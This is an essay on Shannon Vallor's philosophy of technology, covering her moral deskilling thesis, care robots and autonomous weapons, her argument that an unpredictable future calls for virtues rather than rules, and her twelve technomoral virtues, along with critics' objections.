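# Shannon Vallor's technomoral virtues and the ethics of AI

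## Virtue ethics and the moral deskilling thesis, to 2015

Shannon Vallor is an American philosopher of technology. She joined Santa Clara University in California in 2003 and has held a chair in the ethics of data and artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh since 2020. In her book *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she argues that people who face unpredictable technologies need trained character more than fixed rules.

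Vallor's argument belongs to virtue ethics, a group of moral theories that start from good character rather than from rules or consequences. Its proponents include Plato and Aristotle in ancient Greece and Confucian and Buddhist thinkers in Asia, and it still has many defenders. They all understand a virtue as a settled trait, such as honesty, courage or compassion, that reliably disposes a person to act well in certain kinds of situations and to live well in general. People acquire virtues through practice rather than being born with them. They become honest, for example, by repeatedly telling the truth, at first under the supervision of someone who is already honest.

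Suppose a woman asks a friend over dinner what he thought of the novel she spent three years writing, and he thought it was bad. A follower of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, would have the friend ask whether everyone could act on the principle behind his answer. Even a kind lie fails that test, so he may not praise the book. A utilitarian would have him estimate how each possible answer would affect everyone's well-being (her misery tonight, the years she might waste on a sequel) and choose the one with the best total. A virtue ethicist would have him ask what an honest and kind person would do in his place. He would then consider questions that the other two approaches don't make central, such as whether tonight is the right moment, how much to say, which faults she could still fix, and what tone she can bear. All three may recommend telling her the truth gently,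 but they disagree about what makes that the right answer and what the friend needs in order to find it.

Virtue ethicists hold that to act well a person needs practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*: the trained ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, describes it as the capacity that guides a good person's wish to do right, so that she sees what each situation demands and adapts quickly. Good will alone is not enough, because a well-meaning friend can still blurt out the truth in front of other guests.

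Aristotle required that a virtuous person know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm character. A con man may be skilled at reading people and still lack virtue. Vallor therefore treats moral skill as necessary for virtue but not sufficient, a "scaffold or stable grafting site" on which virtue may or may not develop. Her deskilling thesis depends on the claim that moral skill is necessary.

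### From the machine shop to moral skill

The word "deskilling" comes from the sociology of work. Harry Braverman, writing in the Marxist tradition, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that industrial employers had broken skilled work into small tasks and moved the craftsman's knowledge into machines and management routines. Automated tools devalued skills that machinists had taken years to learn, while managers and engineers held more of the knowledge than before. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, stresses that Braverman was writing chiefly about power, specifically workers' loss of control over production to the owners of capital.

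Vallor argues that deskilling, besides harming workers, can destroy skills that are worth having for their own sake. Many people would think it sad if no one could still make a beautiful and useful object by hand, even if machines made plenty of them. She holds that the value of craft skill is "not only paralleled but dwarfed" by that of moral skill.

She argues that moral skill comes from repeated practice, in which learners need models to imitate, real situations to act in, and feedback from their mistakes and from people who are already skilled. Ordinary activities such as nursing, soldiering and conversation provide all this, usually without anyone planning it. A machine that takes over such an activity removes the opportunities to practise. The same can happen when a machine makes the human version seem pointless, so that people stop bothering to learn it. People who miss this practice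 do not develop practical wisdom, and without it even sincere good intentions fall short of virtue. Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skills that occurs when technology removes opportunities to practise them.

Unlike most complaints about automation, the deskilling thesis does not assume that the machine does its job badly. This makes the thesis harder to prove, because the damage would appear in the people standing by and not in the machine's output.

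Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, generalized the idea of moral deskilling and applied it to automated weapons, new media habits and social robots. Habitual multitasking on social media, for example, can deprive people of practice in knowing when to pay attention, and to what. This skill is part of forming a good character, and a person who never practises it may not notice when someone needs her.

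Vallor called the outlook ambiguous. Computers had freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work, which is partly why sociologists had largely dropped the word "deskilling" by then. Technology might likewise lead people to replace lost moral skills with different ones (moral reskilling), or help them gain moral skills through more or better practice (moral upskilling). She also knew that worries about technology's moral effects had often proved wrong. In the 1920s, for example, people feared that the telephone would leave its users isolated and morally stunted. In 2015 she claimed that the opportunities for upskilling were rich but mostly unused, and that market and cultural forces were not promoting them.

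### Robots that give care

Vallor had begun in 2011 by writing about robots that assist or replace people in caring for the old, the sick, the disabled and the young. Other philosophers had mostly asked how such robots would affect the people who receive care. Vallor argued that caregiving also has moral value for the giver, and that this value should be considered too. Caregivers could share the work with robots without giving it up, but because the work is so heavy, she thought it a real possibility that many would hand over a large part of it once they trusted the machines.

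The 2015 article restates the case in terms of skill. As Wong (2019) explains in *Rituals and Machines*, Vallor thinks of caring as something a person can do well or badly. A nurse has to know what her patient needs and how to provide it in a way that comforts him. This know-how involves conversation, touch and empathy, and it grows only through experience with patients. If hospitals and families can buy robots that do the job as well as a person does, or if patients prefer them, human care loses standing and the know-how behind it starts to look obsolete. People also have less caring to do, so fewer of them learn how.

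Vallor accepts care robots if designers and care providers confine them to tasks that overburden caregivers physically or mentally, and if the relief lets caregivers concentrate on caring and keep learning from it. Her general limit on design is that a technology should not interfere with people's opportunity to acquire moral skills.

Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, distinguish service robots, which help with lifting, washing, feeding and monitoring, from companion robots, which talk to people to ease loneliness or slow cognitive decline. Under this limit, a lifting robot on a ward looks easier to accept than a companion robot, because Vallor wants people to keep practising conversation and empathy. But the distinction is not clear-cut, since washing a frail man is heavy, unpleasant work and also one of the main ways a carer learns to touch someone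 with respect.

Voinea and Wangmo follow Vallor in holding that caregiving, when done well, trains carers' empathy. They cite research from 2022 in which caregivers with more developed empathy had higher job satisfaction and less burnout, but add that heavy stress and lack of support can produce "empathy fatigue". If so, an overworked carer may be learning indifference on the job, and a robot that takes on some of her work could protect her moral skill. This supports the narrow use of robots that Vallor allows, and it counts against assuming that more hours of caring make a carer more virtuous.

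Vallor returned to the subject in chapter 9 of *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), which covers robots in both care and combat. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers what people's character would lose if they handed morally significant tasks to machines, and draws on the ancient Confucian philosopher Mengzi's idea that there are troubles "a good human being will not avoid".

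The philosopher Howard Curzer, who discussed the book with Vallor at a conference in 2017, disagreed. In *Yesterday's Virtue Ethicists Meet Tomorrow's High Tech* (2018), he argued that people need the virtue of care less as technology takes over more of the caring, just as few people today can shoe a horse and few are worse off for it. Vallor flatly rejected the claim in her 2018 reply. She wrote that care is a fundamental moral skill without which people cannot hope to flourish together, and that automation can at most help them care better and more readily. Curzer had also suggested that care robots would probably increase human caring. Vallor welcomed the possibility but noted that it was hard to reconcile with his other claim. She added that nobody could take it for granted, since the outcome would depend on the virtues of those who design, use and regulate the robots.

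The reply is convincing on the need for care. Friends, parents and colleagues need this virtue as well as nurses, and robots do not remove that need. But if people can also learn to care by raising children and supporting their friends, losing some bedside practice threatens them less than the 2015 article suggests. Vallor's argument requires either that looking after dependent people teaches something the rest of life does not, or that machines will also reduce the other opportunities to learn care.

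### Whose problem is it?

Wong accepts that moral deskilling is a real danger but finds Vallor's account of how people acquire moral skill underdeveloped. He argues that remedies depend on such an account, and he compares several accounts using a classification by the philosopher Nancy Snow. On a common-sense view, people acquire virtues while trying to be good at something else. A teacher who wants to teach well, for example, becomes fair and conscientious. This view provides no remedy when a robot makes the role redundant, because the motive for practising disappears with the role. Wong attributes to Vallor the view that learners work at virtue deliberately, as a chess player works at chess, and can explain what they are doing and why.

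Wong objects that this second view turns deskilling into a personal failing. If virtue depends on conscious individual effort, each person is responsible for choosing her devices wisely, and anyone who ends up deskilled has chosen badly. He thinks this blames people for things they do not control and credits them with far more rationality and freedom than they have. Shifting the responsibility to designers does not help much, since they too work within social, political and cultural limits.

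Wong proposes Confucian ritual, or *li*, as a better guide. It covers both ceremonies and everyday etiquette: how to receive a guest, how to dress, how to behave towards a parent. On a duty-based theory, people might care for the elderly out of respect for their autonomy, and on a consequence-based theory, because of the good it does. Ritual specifies the gestures and bearing with which to give that care, and by performing it people gradually come to feel what the gestures express. On this view, a care robot is objectionable when it leads a community to neglect its rituals of care, and acceptable when it helps people carry them out. Wong would also build ritual into devices, and he takes from the design literature the example of a mobile phone that shouts back at an owner who is talking too loudly in public.

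The charge that Vallor blames individuals is only partly fair. Her 2015 article identifies market and cultural forces as the obstacle, and her proposals for the armed forces address commanders, educators and system designers, not private soldiers. Wong's criticism that she says little about how learning works is more convincing, though her 2016 book partly fills this gap with a whole part on moral self-cultivation that draws on Confucian sources. Wong admits that ritual has its own weakness. It changes slowly, so a technology that alters a practice fast enough may leave a community with rituals that no longer apply to anything.

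### Soldiers and autonomous weapons

Vallor developed the military case in her 2013 paper for a NATO-sponsored conference on cyber conflict. She says soldiers can be virtuous even though war cannot, and that ideals such as courage, honour, integrity and compassion keep them within the moral community. Those ideals restrain violence against civilians and, to a degree, between enemies. They also help soldiers live with what they have done and give their society a reason to welcome them back. Where armies abandon these ideals, as in Cambodia, Rwanda and Srebrenica, distrust and fear last for generations after the fighting.

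Vallor argues that if autonomous weapons take over decisions about when lethal force is justified, soldiers will no longer learn how to make them. Other critics of these weapons usually warned that machines would kill the wrong people. Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's prediction that robots will one day make fewer such errors than the best-trained soldiers. In a related 2014 chapter, *Armed Robots and Military Virtue*, she adds that this loss of skill could harm civilians as well as soldiers, whether or not casualties fall, because rules of engagement get some of their restraining force from the expectation of virtuous motives.

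Armed forces commonly answer that a human being will stay "on the loop", supervising the weapon and able to veto its actions. Vallor doubts that this would preserve moral skill. Several systems already in service left the operator a fraction of a second to object, and planners expected one person to oversee dozens or even hundreds of machines. People also tend to trust a computer's judgment over their own (automation bias). Vallor's most original point is that a person is fit to overrule a decision only after making many decisions of that kind and being corrected by others. For example, a program that defends a government network might ask an officer to approve each counter-attack. If software has made all such decisions for years, no officer will have had the practice that would make this approval worth anything.

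Vallor grants the objection that soldiers in combat rarely have time for moral reflection. But she argues that stopping an operation from collapsing into slaughter takes remarkable moral skill, and that the danger of catastrophe rises steeply if nobody in the chain of command has it. The 2015 article gives the example of Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968.

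The remedy is less clear. Vallor thinks a complete retreat from automation might be ideal but is unlikely. Teaching programmers ethics would not replace the practice they lack, and she doubts that simulators carry enough moral weight. She would prefer to confine automated methods to situations in which human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to leave soldiers with real responsibility everywhere else. She would also use the technology for upskilling. Systems could point out morally important features of a battlefield, or show soldiers how their decision-making habits compare with the standards of their profession.

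Vallor discounted a 2012 US directive on human control of autonomous weapons partly because it was due to expire after ten years. The Pentagon has instead kept updating it, Ringquist and Thompson report in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), and it still requires designs that allow for human judgment over the use of force. Her worry about speed has held up better. Ringquist and Thompson, both instructors at a US Army staff school, describe Israeli targeting systems in Gaza whose output, by late 2023, served as a recommendation for lethal action within twenty seconds or less, with a reputed error rate of ten per cent. They also give an American goal for 2025 of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Humans still made the final decisions in the Israeli case, they note, but twenty seconds leaves little time for the deliberation from which Vallor expects soldiers to learn.

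Hovd disputes the premise that soldiers can learn military virtue only in war. Vallor wrote in the 2015 article that words like "courage" and "discipline" become more than slogans "only in the actual practical context of war". Hovd objects that, taken at face value, this disconnects military virtue from the courage and decency of ordinary life. Civilians would then have no standing to judge their own armed forces, and most soldiers would never acquire military virtue, since they see too little combat to form a habit. He also uses Vallor's own example, Thompson, to argue against her. Thompson grew up in a family that prized discipline and openly rejected the racism around it, and he had been a boy scout and an active churchgoer. He had therefore probably developed much of the virtue he showed at My Lai before he went to war.

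This is a strong point against the 2015 passage, though Vallor's position in 2013 was milder. She wrote then that compassion and courage call for different conduct in battle and in civic life, which suggests that each is a single virtue applied differently in the two settings. A decent upbringing may explain why Thompson wanted to stop the killing, but it explains less well how a person learns what proportionate force looks like in a particular village. The deskilling thesis requires only that this practical knowledge can be lost.

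Hovd's own account places the danger in institutions. A good basketball player can become a worse one when the league changes the rules, even if he hasn't changed. Technology, he argues, can likewise deskill officers by changing what their institution can do. Drones made air strikes possible with less money, manpower and political risk, so the United States carried out many more of them. Its lawyers kept defending the strikes as limited and proportionate by considering the technology in itself, which left out what it meant for civilians to live under constantly circling aircraft. This could happen without anyone losing personal moral skill. The people in charge applied old judgments to an action whose scale had changed its character, so Hovd looks for deskilling among military leaders before drone operators.

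He goes further and says that moving moral knowledge from people's heads into technical design and institutional procedure is largely unproblematic, as long as the institution keeps it. Vallor disagrees outright, because she thinks the skill is worth having in human beings. Their accounts of the practical dangers are broadly compatible, however. An institution that misjudges the scale of its actions needs members with the practical wisdom to notice, and those members need to have had some opportunity to learn it.

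### The evidence

Vallor wrote that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on how they use it. The research she could cite concerned the technical skills of Braverman's machinists, nurses who had given up part of their work to less qualified aides and monitoring equipment, and military snipers whose expertise was at risk of becoming obsolete. This research doesn't settle whether technology erodes moral skill, because a nurse can lose the ability to read a chart unaided and stay just as perceptive with her patients, or grow callous while keeping all her technical skills.

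*Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research plan from the Australian National University, shows how one might test the moral deskilling thesis. The team, led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, identifies two ways automation could lead to moral deskilling. The first is Vallor's, that people lose moral skill through lack of practice. The second is that people tend to defer to automated systems, and because many AI systems give verdicts without reasons, their users may get used to moral conclusions without arguments. If a court's rulings came from such a system, lawyers would study how to predict it and would stop thinking about what justice requires.

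The team proposed a laboratory experiment. Participants would do a task in which they, a machine, or both made the moral decisions, and would then get a chance to cheat on another task. More cheating after full automation would only partly support the thesis, because cheating shows a lapse of motivation more than a lack of know-how, and Vallor distinguishes the two. A laboratory session also cannot reproduce the years of missed practice that she expects to cause the harm.

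The plan also raises a practical concern from older research on automation. The better an automated system handles routine cases, the less practice its human overseers get, and the harder the cases that reach them when it fails. As one remedy, the team suggests having the system pass a random sample of its decisions to people so that they maintain their skills.

More recent work has extended the argument without testing it. Voinea and Wangmo base their recommendations for robot design on existing research on caregivers. Ringquist and Thompson argue that officers who routinely defer to AI advice risk losing practical wisdom even when the advice is good, but they explicitly decline to judge whether this happened to the commanders in Gaza. Neither work compares people's moral judgment before and after they begin to rely on AI. In the meantime, Ringquist and Thompson recommend that officers learn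 to plan operations both with and without AI.

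## The 2016 argument that an unpredictable future calls for virtues rather than rules

The deskilling thesis is about what technology can do to people's character. In *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor asks which traits of character people need in order to live well with technology, and she starts from how little anyone can foresee. Vallor (2016), in *Envisioning the Good Life in the 21st Century and Beyond*, the introduction to the book, calls the problem acute technosocial opacity: technology changes life so fast and unpredictably that people can hardly tell what the human future will look like. ("Technosocial" is her word for social life together with the technologies that shape it.) Her argument runs as follows:

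1. Moral guidance helps people only if it fits the situations they will meet.
2. Technology now changes those situations quickly and unpredictably.
3. Utilitarian forecasts and Kantian universal maxims both require foresight that people therefore lack.
4. Trained moral judgment requires less foresight, because people exercise it once they are in the situation.
5. So people should cultivate virtue as widely as possible, instead of relying mainly on fixed rules or calculations.

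Vallor defends the first premise against the objection that a principle like "do not lie" seems to hold in any century. She argues that even a timeless principle guides people only if they can picture how following it today will make life better tomorrow. Without such a picture, the principle may also fail to motivate them. Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could take that picture for granted because, barring war or natural disaster, they could reasonably expect their children to face much the same moral problems as they did.

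The second premise concerns how people will use new devices more than the devices themselves. Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt" (1950) describes a family whose automated house anticipates its wishes, and wealthy families now live in something close to it. But the mother in the story complains that the house leaves her too little to do and too much time to think, and Vallor points out that no parent with a smartphone has that complaint. Bradbury predicted the technology but not how people would live with it, which is the part that matters for ethics.

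A Kantian deciding whether to accept constant surveillance illustrates the third premise. She has to imagine a world in which everyone accepts it, which requires knowing who will control the recordings, who can see them and what they will do with them. A utilitarian has to estimate the total effect on happiness, which depends on what many other people choose and on how several new technologies combine. Vallor cites John Stuart Mill's own remark that utilitarian reasoning relies in practice on centuries of experience of what makes people happy in a familiar environment. That experience is less useful when the environment keeps changing. Existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, make the estimate harder still. Geoengineering, for example, might prevent a catastrophe or cause one, and nobody knows enough to estimate the odds.

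In 2017 the legal philosopher John Danaher, discussing the opening chapters, compared the fourth premise to teaching law. A law lecturer knows that some of the rules he teaches will soon be out of date, so he trains his students to analyse whatever law they find. Vallor wants moral education to work in a similar way, producing people who understand others' feelings and motives, notice what matters morally in a situation, and can devise a response even when the situation is new to them.

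Vallor expects the future to become more opaque, and she offers the virtues as a strategy for coping with this rather than a way to prevent it. She compares them to "a blind man's cane". She admits that starting is hard, because people who handle technology unwisely often don't see that they need more wisdom. She proposes beginning with traditional moral education, which would motivate people to design technologies that encourage better habits. Those habits would in turn make them wiser designers. American Scientist's *The Obligation to Act* (2021) treats opacity as a reason to be more alert to the consequences of innovation, however hard they are to see.

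### A rule for automated messages

Vallor's examples of what was new in 2016 include apps that nudge bosses to write nicer emails to their employees. Suppose a company at that time had required a label on any message that a machine sent, so that the recipient would know no person wrote it. The rule would have suited out-of-office replies, delivery notices and newsletters, because almost every message then came from either a person or a template.

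By 2026, people have personal AI agents that write emails and buy things for them. Ana, a manager at the company, tells hers to deal with her inbox. It moves a meeting with a supplier, orders a birthday present for her mother, and drafts a condolence letter to a colleague whose husband has died, which Ana skims and approves. The rule doesn't cover the birthday present, since buying is not messaging. It requires a label on the note to the supplier, who doesn't care who wrote it. It arguably doesn't require one on the condolence letter, because Ana pressed "send", yet this is the message most likely to hurt someone who learns that an agent wrote it. The company could extend the rule to everything an agent touches, but then nearly every message would carry the label and people would stop noticing it.

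The general theories would have struggled in 2016 too. A Kantian would have had to ask whether everyone could let machines write in their name, without knowing whether recipients would mind or would have agents read their mail. A utilitarian would have had to weigh the hours saved against the trust lost, which depends on how many other people use agents. An honest and caring person doesn't need to make either prediction. Once she has the agent, she can see that the supplier wants a time and the colleague wants to hear from her, so she writes the letter to the colleague herself.

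This supports Vallor's case against detailed codes better than her case against principles. The rule failed, but its purpose of not misleading people about who is addressing them still applies. A Kantian deciding in 2026 also knows as much about agents as anyone else. Danaher agreed that abstract principles falter without knowledge of the context, but he would keep them as a starting point because they help people work out what evidence to look for.

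The advantage of trained judgment is that people can wait for the facts before deciding. That is little help to the engineers and legislators who must decide in advance what agents may do. Judgment also cannot replace information. If the agent has passed Ana's home address to a marketing firm, she will not discover this through good character.

### Why a global ethic, and why these three traditions

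Vallor wants a global ethic because technology has created problems that no country can solve alone. In an interview in the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Tech on Earth Episode Transcripts*, she gives nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics as examples, and says that failure to manage such problems could end the human race. People with different moral outlooks have to understand one another to cooperate on them. Vallor thinks there are many good ways to live and does not want a single set of norms for the whole world. But she believes virtue ethics translates between cultures more readily than other moral theories, since virtues such as courage, honesty and compassion recur in many cultures, even if people express them differently.

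She therefore looks for what Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics have in common. *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* (Williams, 2018) explains her distinction between thick moral concepts, which carry the detail of a particular tradition, and thin ones, which give only an outline. She finds four commitments that the traditions share at the thin level: an idea of the highest human good, a belief that virtues are states of character that people cultivate, a practical path for cultivating them, and a view of what human beings are generally like. The traditions disagree on the detail, and Vallor rejects some of it outright, including Aristotle's defence of slavery and his belief that women are inferior to men.

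Each tradition also makes up for gaps in the others. Aristotle explains practical wisdom and how character grows out of repeated action, but he had little interest in the ethics of family life, which is central to Confucian thought. Confucians also treat ritual as something to perform with feeling and style, which helps keep it responsive rather than rote. In her 2018 reply to critics, Vallor calls Aristotle "damnably inattentive" to suffering and vulnerability. Buddhism adds close attention to suffering and the habit of seeing one's own situation as part of a larger whole.

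### Seven elements of moral self-cultivation

Moral self-cultivation is the deliberate, lifelong practice of improving one's own character. In a 2022 Carnegie Council podcast, Vallor said that cultures with very different accounts of virtue share underlying practices of self-cultivation. Her book identifies seven elements of moral self-cultivation.

The process begins with moral habituation. A learner imitates moral exemplars (people or communities who model virtue) and repeats acts that are right or nearly right. Acts that were unpleasant at first become easier and eventually enjoyable, which gives her the self-control to take on harder ones. If Ana has always left condolence letters to her agent, the first one she writes herself will be awkward, but they will become less so with practice.

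Relational understanding means seeing what one owes to particular people as a daughter, a boss or a neighbour. Under some modern theories, people should set such ties aside and reason as impartial observers. Virtue ethicists are sceptical of this, because Ana has obligations to her colleague that a stranger does not have. She also needs reflective self-examination, which means regularly reviewing her conduct against her ideals. If she discovers that she uses the agent to dodge awkward conversations, she can correct that fault, which general advice about honesty might not have helped her notice. Intentional self-direction begins when a person takes responsibility for her own character because she wants to be good, and no longer only because others expect it. This is harder for people who lack basic necessities, so it depends partly on circumstances they do not control.

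The remaining elements apply to particular decisions. Moral attention is the ability to notice which facts of a situation matter morally, and why. Ana has to notice the bereaved colleague among sixty emails before she can decide what to do about her. According to *Shannon Vallor's "technomoral virtues"*, a summary of the book on the forum LessWrong, Vallor finds the question of how people develop this ability "undertheorized in classical virtue ethics". The gap is a problem for her because attention is also one of the skills she thinks media habits endanger.

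Prudential judgment is the ability to choose the best means to a good end in a particular case, such as whether to offer condolences by letter, phone call or visit, and whether to do so today or after the funeral. The last element, the appropriate extension of moral concern, means caring about those who deserve it, and judging well when, how much and in what way to do so. Vallor considers it the hardest to cultivate. Mahayana Buddhists practise it through a meditation in which they imagine exchanging places with others. Vallor would like new exercises of this kind to extend concern to things people did not evolve to care about, such as the oceans and the climate.

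### Does the comparison hold?

Three philosophers who discussed the book with Vallor at the 2017 conference questioned her use of the traditions. In *Finding a Place for Buddhism in the Ethics of the Future*, McRae (2018) welcomed a work on virtue that looked beyond Aristotle, but asked whether the Buddhist material was merely ornamental in an essentially Aristotelian project. She also asked whether it made sense to compare one Greek thinker with a tradition that spans continents and millennia. Vallor answered that her purpose was practical rather than historical. In her view, people with irreconcilable ideas of the good life now have to cooperate, and they can start by recognising that Aristotle's model of virtue is only one of several that have endured.

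McRae also doubted that Buddhists rely on moral exemplars as Aristotle and the Confucians do, because Buddhists think that what is best depends on what a person is psychologically capable of at the time. In one story, the Buddha in a former life gives away his wife and children. Vallor agreed that ordinary Buddhists should not copy him, and said that such stories widen their sense of what compassion might involve. Buddhists also deny that there is a lasting self, which makes it unclear whose character a person would be cultivating. Vallor replied that practice can noticeably change how someone responds to the world, whether or not there is a permanent self, and that few practising Buddhists would deny this.

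These are good answers, but the opacity argument does not depend on them, because none of its five steps relies on Buddhism. The Buddhist and Confucian material supports the separate claim that virtue ethics can give people from different cultures a common language.

Howard Curzer objected that the Confucian mean and the Buddhist Middle Way differ from Aristotle's mean, which places each virtue between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. He also objected that Aristotle has no notion of extending moral concern. Vallor largely accepted the first point. She said that Aristotle's mean is a rule of thumb, and that the other traditions have their own rules of thumb about measure and balance. On the second, she replied that she had called Aristotle's position obscure in her book and had offered a speculative reconstruction from his account of friendship. If the reconstruction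 fails, she wrote, "so much the worse for Aristotle". She was looking for "conceptual resonances", ideas close enough to support a conversation between traditions, and had never claimed that the ideas were equivalent.

A sympathetic reader could find resonance between almost any two traditions, though, and one of the seven elements may belong to only two of the three traditions here. People can still use the list, but it is weaker evidence of something that all virtue traditions share.

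Don Howard asked why Vallor had chosen only these three traditions. She replied that no single book could cover every tradition and that she had wanted to offer a "proof of concept". She granted that Islamic, Hindu, Jewish, Orthodox Christian, African and Native American traditions have their own languages of moral development, some of them harder to relate to virtue ethics than others. Those harder cases would test her approach better, since the three traditions she picked share an especially strong interest in self-cultivation.

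### Objections to the main argument

Danaher mainly worries about how people can tell that their moral judgment is improving. A chess player who misjudges a position finds out when she loses, but someone who misjudges a moral situation may get no such signal and may simply grow more confident. Danaher thinks people have to check their moral decisions against abstract standards, such as the preference for pleasure over pain, the value of individual autonomy, and the general superiority of impartial rules over partial ones. If he is right, virtue ethicists need the kind of principle that Vallor finds inadequate.

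The seven elements provide part of an answer, because learners can correct themselves by watching exemplars and reviewing their own conduct. But learners need to know whom to imitate. Huff, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that this has become harder because industrialization and new forms of transport and communication have fragmented the families and local communities that shared exemplars. Ana's colleagues may admire a manager who clears three hundred emails a day and never writes one himself. If she learns from him, she will practise a vice, which an abstract standard might help her see.

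Danaher also objected that Vallor replaces fixed principles with a fixed human nature. She holds, for instance, that people in all times and places have needed family, friendship and community to flourish. Future technologies might let people rewrite their own desires and moods, or connect their minds so closely that individual character no longer meant much. Danaher was unsure how seriously to take these possibilities, and he had read only about 65 pages of the book. But Curzer raised a similar worry about enhancement, and Vallor replied that it was "a very real concern" to which she had devoted a chapter. The objection does not affect her advice to people as they are now, but it does mean that a theory designed for unforeseeable change has to assume that human nature will stay the same.

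Huff thinks Vallor sometimes exaggerates what is new. Navigating a canoe by the stars is very different from flying on an airliner, and people exercise courage differently in each. The move from farms to factories transformed family life long before computers. Vallor agrees that technology has always shaped people's opportunities for moral life, and said so in a talk before the book came out, which Raicu reports in *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* (2016). She claims that the speed and global reach of its effects are new, and Huff grants that the pace of change has become a major feature of moral life. Jeffrey Bilbro, in *Scale Matters* (2018), doubts that the reach is so new, since choices made in Spain affected the fate of the Maya five centuries ago. If opacity is an old condition, older moral theories have already had to cope with it, and their failure today is less certain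 than Vallor suggests.

Both reviewers also doubt that people can achieve a global ethic. Huff observes that Christians, Muslims, liberal democrats and Marxists have all tried to build a worldwide community around shared moral principles, and that their efforts have competed for centuries without resolution. He suggests a smaller goal, a shared vocabulary in which cultures can discuss virtue. Bilbro argues that people form virtues in families, churches and workplaces. He cites the Amish as a community that can hold a real conversation about which technologies serve its idea of the common good. Williams adds that some people profit from the present lack of wisdom and will resist any attempt to change it.

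In a passage that Bilbro quotes, Vallor answers such doubts by listing the alternatives: giving up hope, trusting to luck, or praying for divine rescue. That is a reason to want a global ethic, but not evidence that people can have one. In a more modest reply in 2018, she compares her aim to the Federation in *Star Trek*, whose members share the virtues they need for their common affairs and otherwise keep their own customs. This is close to Huff's proposal, although it still requires people to share some character traits as well as a vocabulary.

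Curzer's point about speed is the most damaging objection because it uses the second premise to undermine the fourth. People form habits by repeating acts in similar situations. If technology changes situations fast enough to make rules obsolete, it may make habits obsolete too. Ana will hardly have learned when to write for herself before the next device changes what a personal letter means. Wong admitted a similar weakness in Confucian ritual.

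Vallor replied that people will need habits of improvisation and experiment, along with more flexible rituals. But she conceded that a habit may stop being a habit if it becomes too fluid. If so, she wrote, there may be a limit to how fast and how often new technologies ought to disrupt people's lives, and innovation should leave room for moral learning. No law of nature or economics forces societies to replace things that still work. This reply is reasonable, but it means that virtue can help people cope with an unpredictable future only if somebody limits the pace of change. A society that wants to do that will probably need binding rules.

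## The twelve technomoral virtues and what they ask of people and institutions

A society that wants to slow some technologies and keep others needs people who can tell which is which. In chapter 6 of *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor lists twelve traits that she thinks such people need. She calls them technomoral virtues, meaning long-recognised traits of good character adapted to life with emerging technologies. In plain words, and following a summary of the book hosted by Riseup, they are:

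| Virtue | Plain definition |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Respecting the truth, and knowing how to show that respect when using technology |
| Self-control | Choosing, and ideally wanting, the things that most help people flourish now and later |
| Humility | Accepting the limits of technical knowledge, staying open to surprise, and giving up the faith that new technology always brings mastery |
| Justice | Seeking a fair share-out of technology's benefits and risks, and caring how it affects people's rights, dignity and welfare |
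| Courage | Fearing and hoping intelligently about what new technologies may bring |
| Empathy | Being open to other people's emotions in a way that leads to caring action |
| Care | Meeting other people's needs in person, with skill, attention and feeling |
| Civility | Wanting to live well with fellow citizens of a networked world, by deliberating, arguing and working with them |
| Flexibility | Adjusting one's actions, beliefs and feelings when conditions are new, unstable or frustrating |
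| Perspective | Seeing each moral question as part of a larger moral whole |
| Magnanimity | Having moral ambition, leading others well, and rising above petty quarrels |
| Technomoral wisdom | Uniting the other eleven virtues, and the habits that build them, in a single way of living |

### Old traits under new conditions

In the book's introduction, Vallor says that the technomoral virtues cannot be radically new traits, because they have to fit existing human psychology. But people exercise them in new ways. Respect for truth is as old as ethics, but today it may require checking whether a photograph is real before forwarding it. Courage in Vallor's sense rules out both panicking about every new device and never worrying about any of them.

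Graeff (2024), in *Technology and the Virtues book review*, counts care among the new virtues on the list because it draws on feminist care ethics, which puts looking after other people at the centre of morality. People cared for one another long before that theory existed, so Vallor can still call the capacity old, but ranking it beside courage and justice is new.

Vallor defines some of the virtues more strictly than everyday usage does. In *Virtue Ethics and a Technomoral Framework for Online Activism*, Cruz and Plaisance (2021) explain that Vallor separates empathy from sympathy. A person can feel sympathy for a crowd of strangers without distinguishing between them, but she can usually feel empathy only for particular people whose feelings she shares. Empathy must also move her to act, so adding a sad face to a post about an earthquake does not count as empathy.

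Vallor offers the list as a starting point and expects people to add to it as technology changes. She also attaches related traits to each virtue, and the virtues overlap because some of these traits recur. Patience, for example, appears under both self-control and flexibility. Raicu, a colleague of Vallor's at Santa Clara, asked in 2016 whether people who accuse Silicon Valley of lacking empathy are really noticing a lack of humility and perspective.

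Wisdom comes last because each of the other virtues can go wrong on its own. Cruz and Plaisance give an example from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. After the FBI released blurry photographs of the suspects, a Reddit user posted pictures of one suspect beside pictures of Sunil Tripathi, a missing young man who had nothing to do with the attack, and crowds on social media turned on his family. Cruz and Plaisance treat the episode as a failure of humility. Many who joined in probably thought they were being brave and serving justice, and more courage would only have made them more dangerous. A wise person would have wanted the bomber caught but also recognized that a blurry photograph was weak evidence of who he was.

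### Social media

In the third part of the book, Vallor applies the list to particular technologies. The chapter on social media concerns services that offer company and entertainment at any moment and let people drop whatever bores them. In a passage that Cruz and Plaisance quote, Vallor warns that a "frictionless world", in which people kept up only the relationships that pleased and stimulated them, would diminish everyone.

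Self-control is the most obvious virtue at stake. Phones put games, pornography, news and office work within reach at every hour, which Vallor considers a harder test of self-control than the technologies they replaced. By her definition, resisting temptation is only part of the virtue. If Ana, the manager with the AI agent, forces herself to leave her phone in her bag during dinner, she has made progress, but she has the full virtue when she would rather talk to her family.

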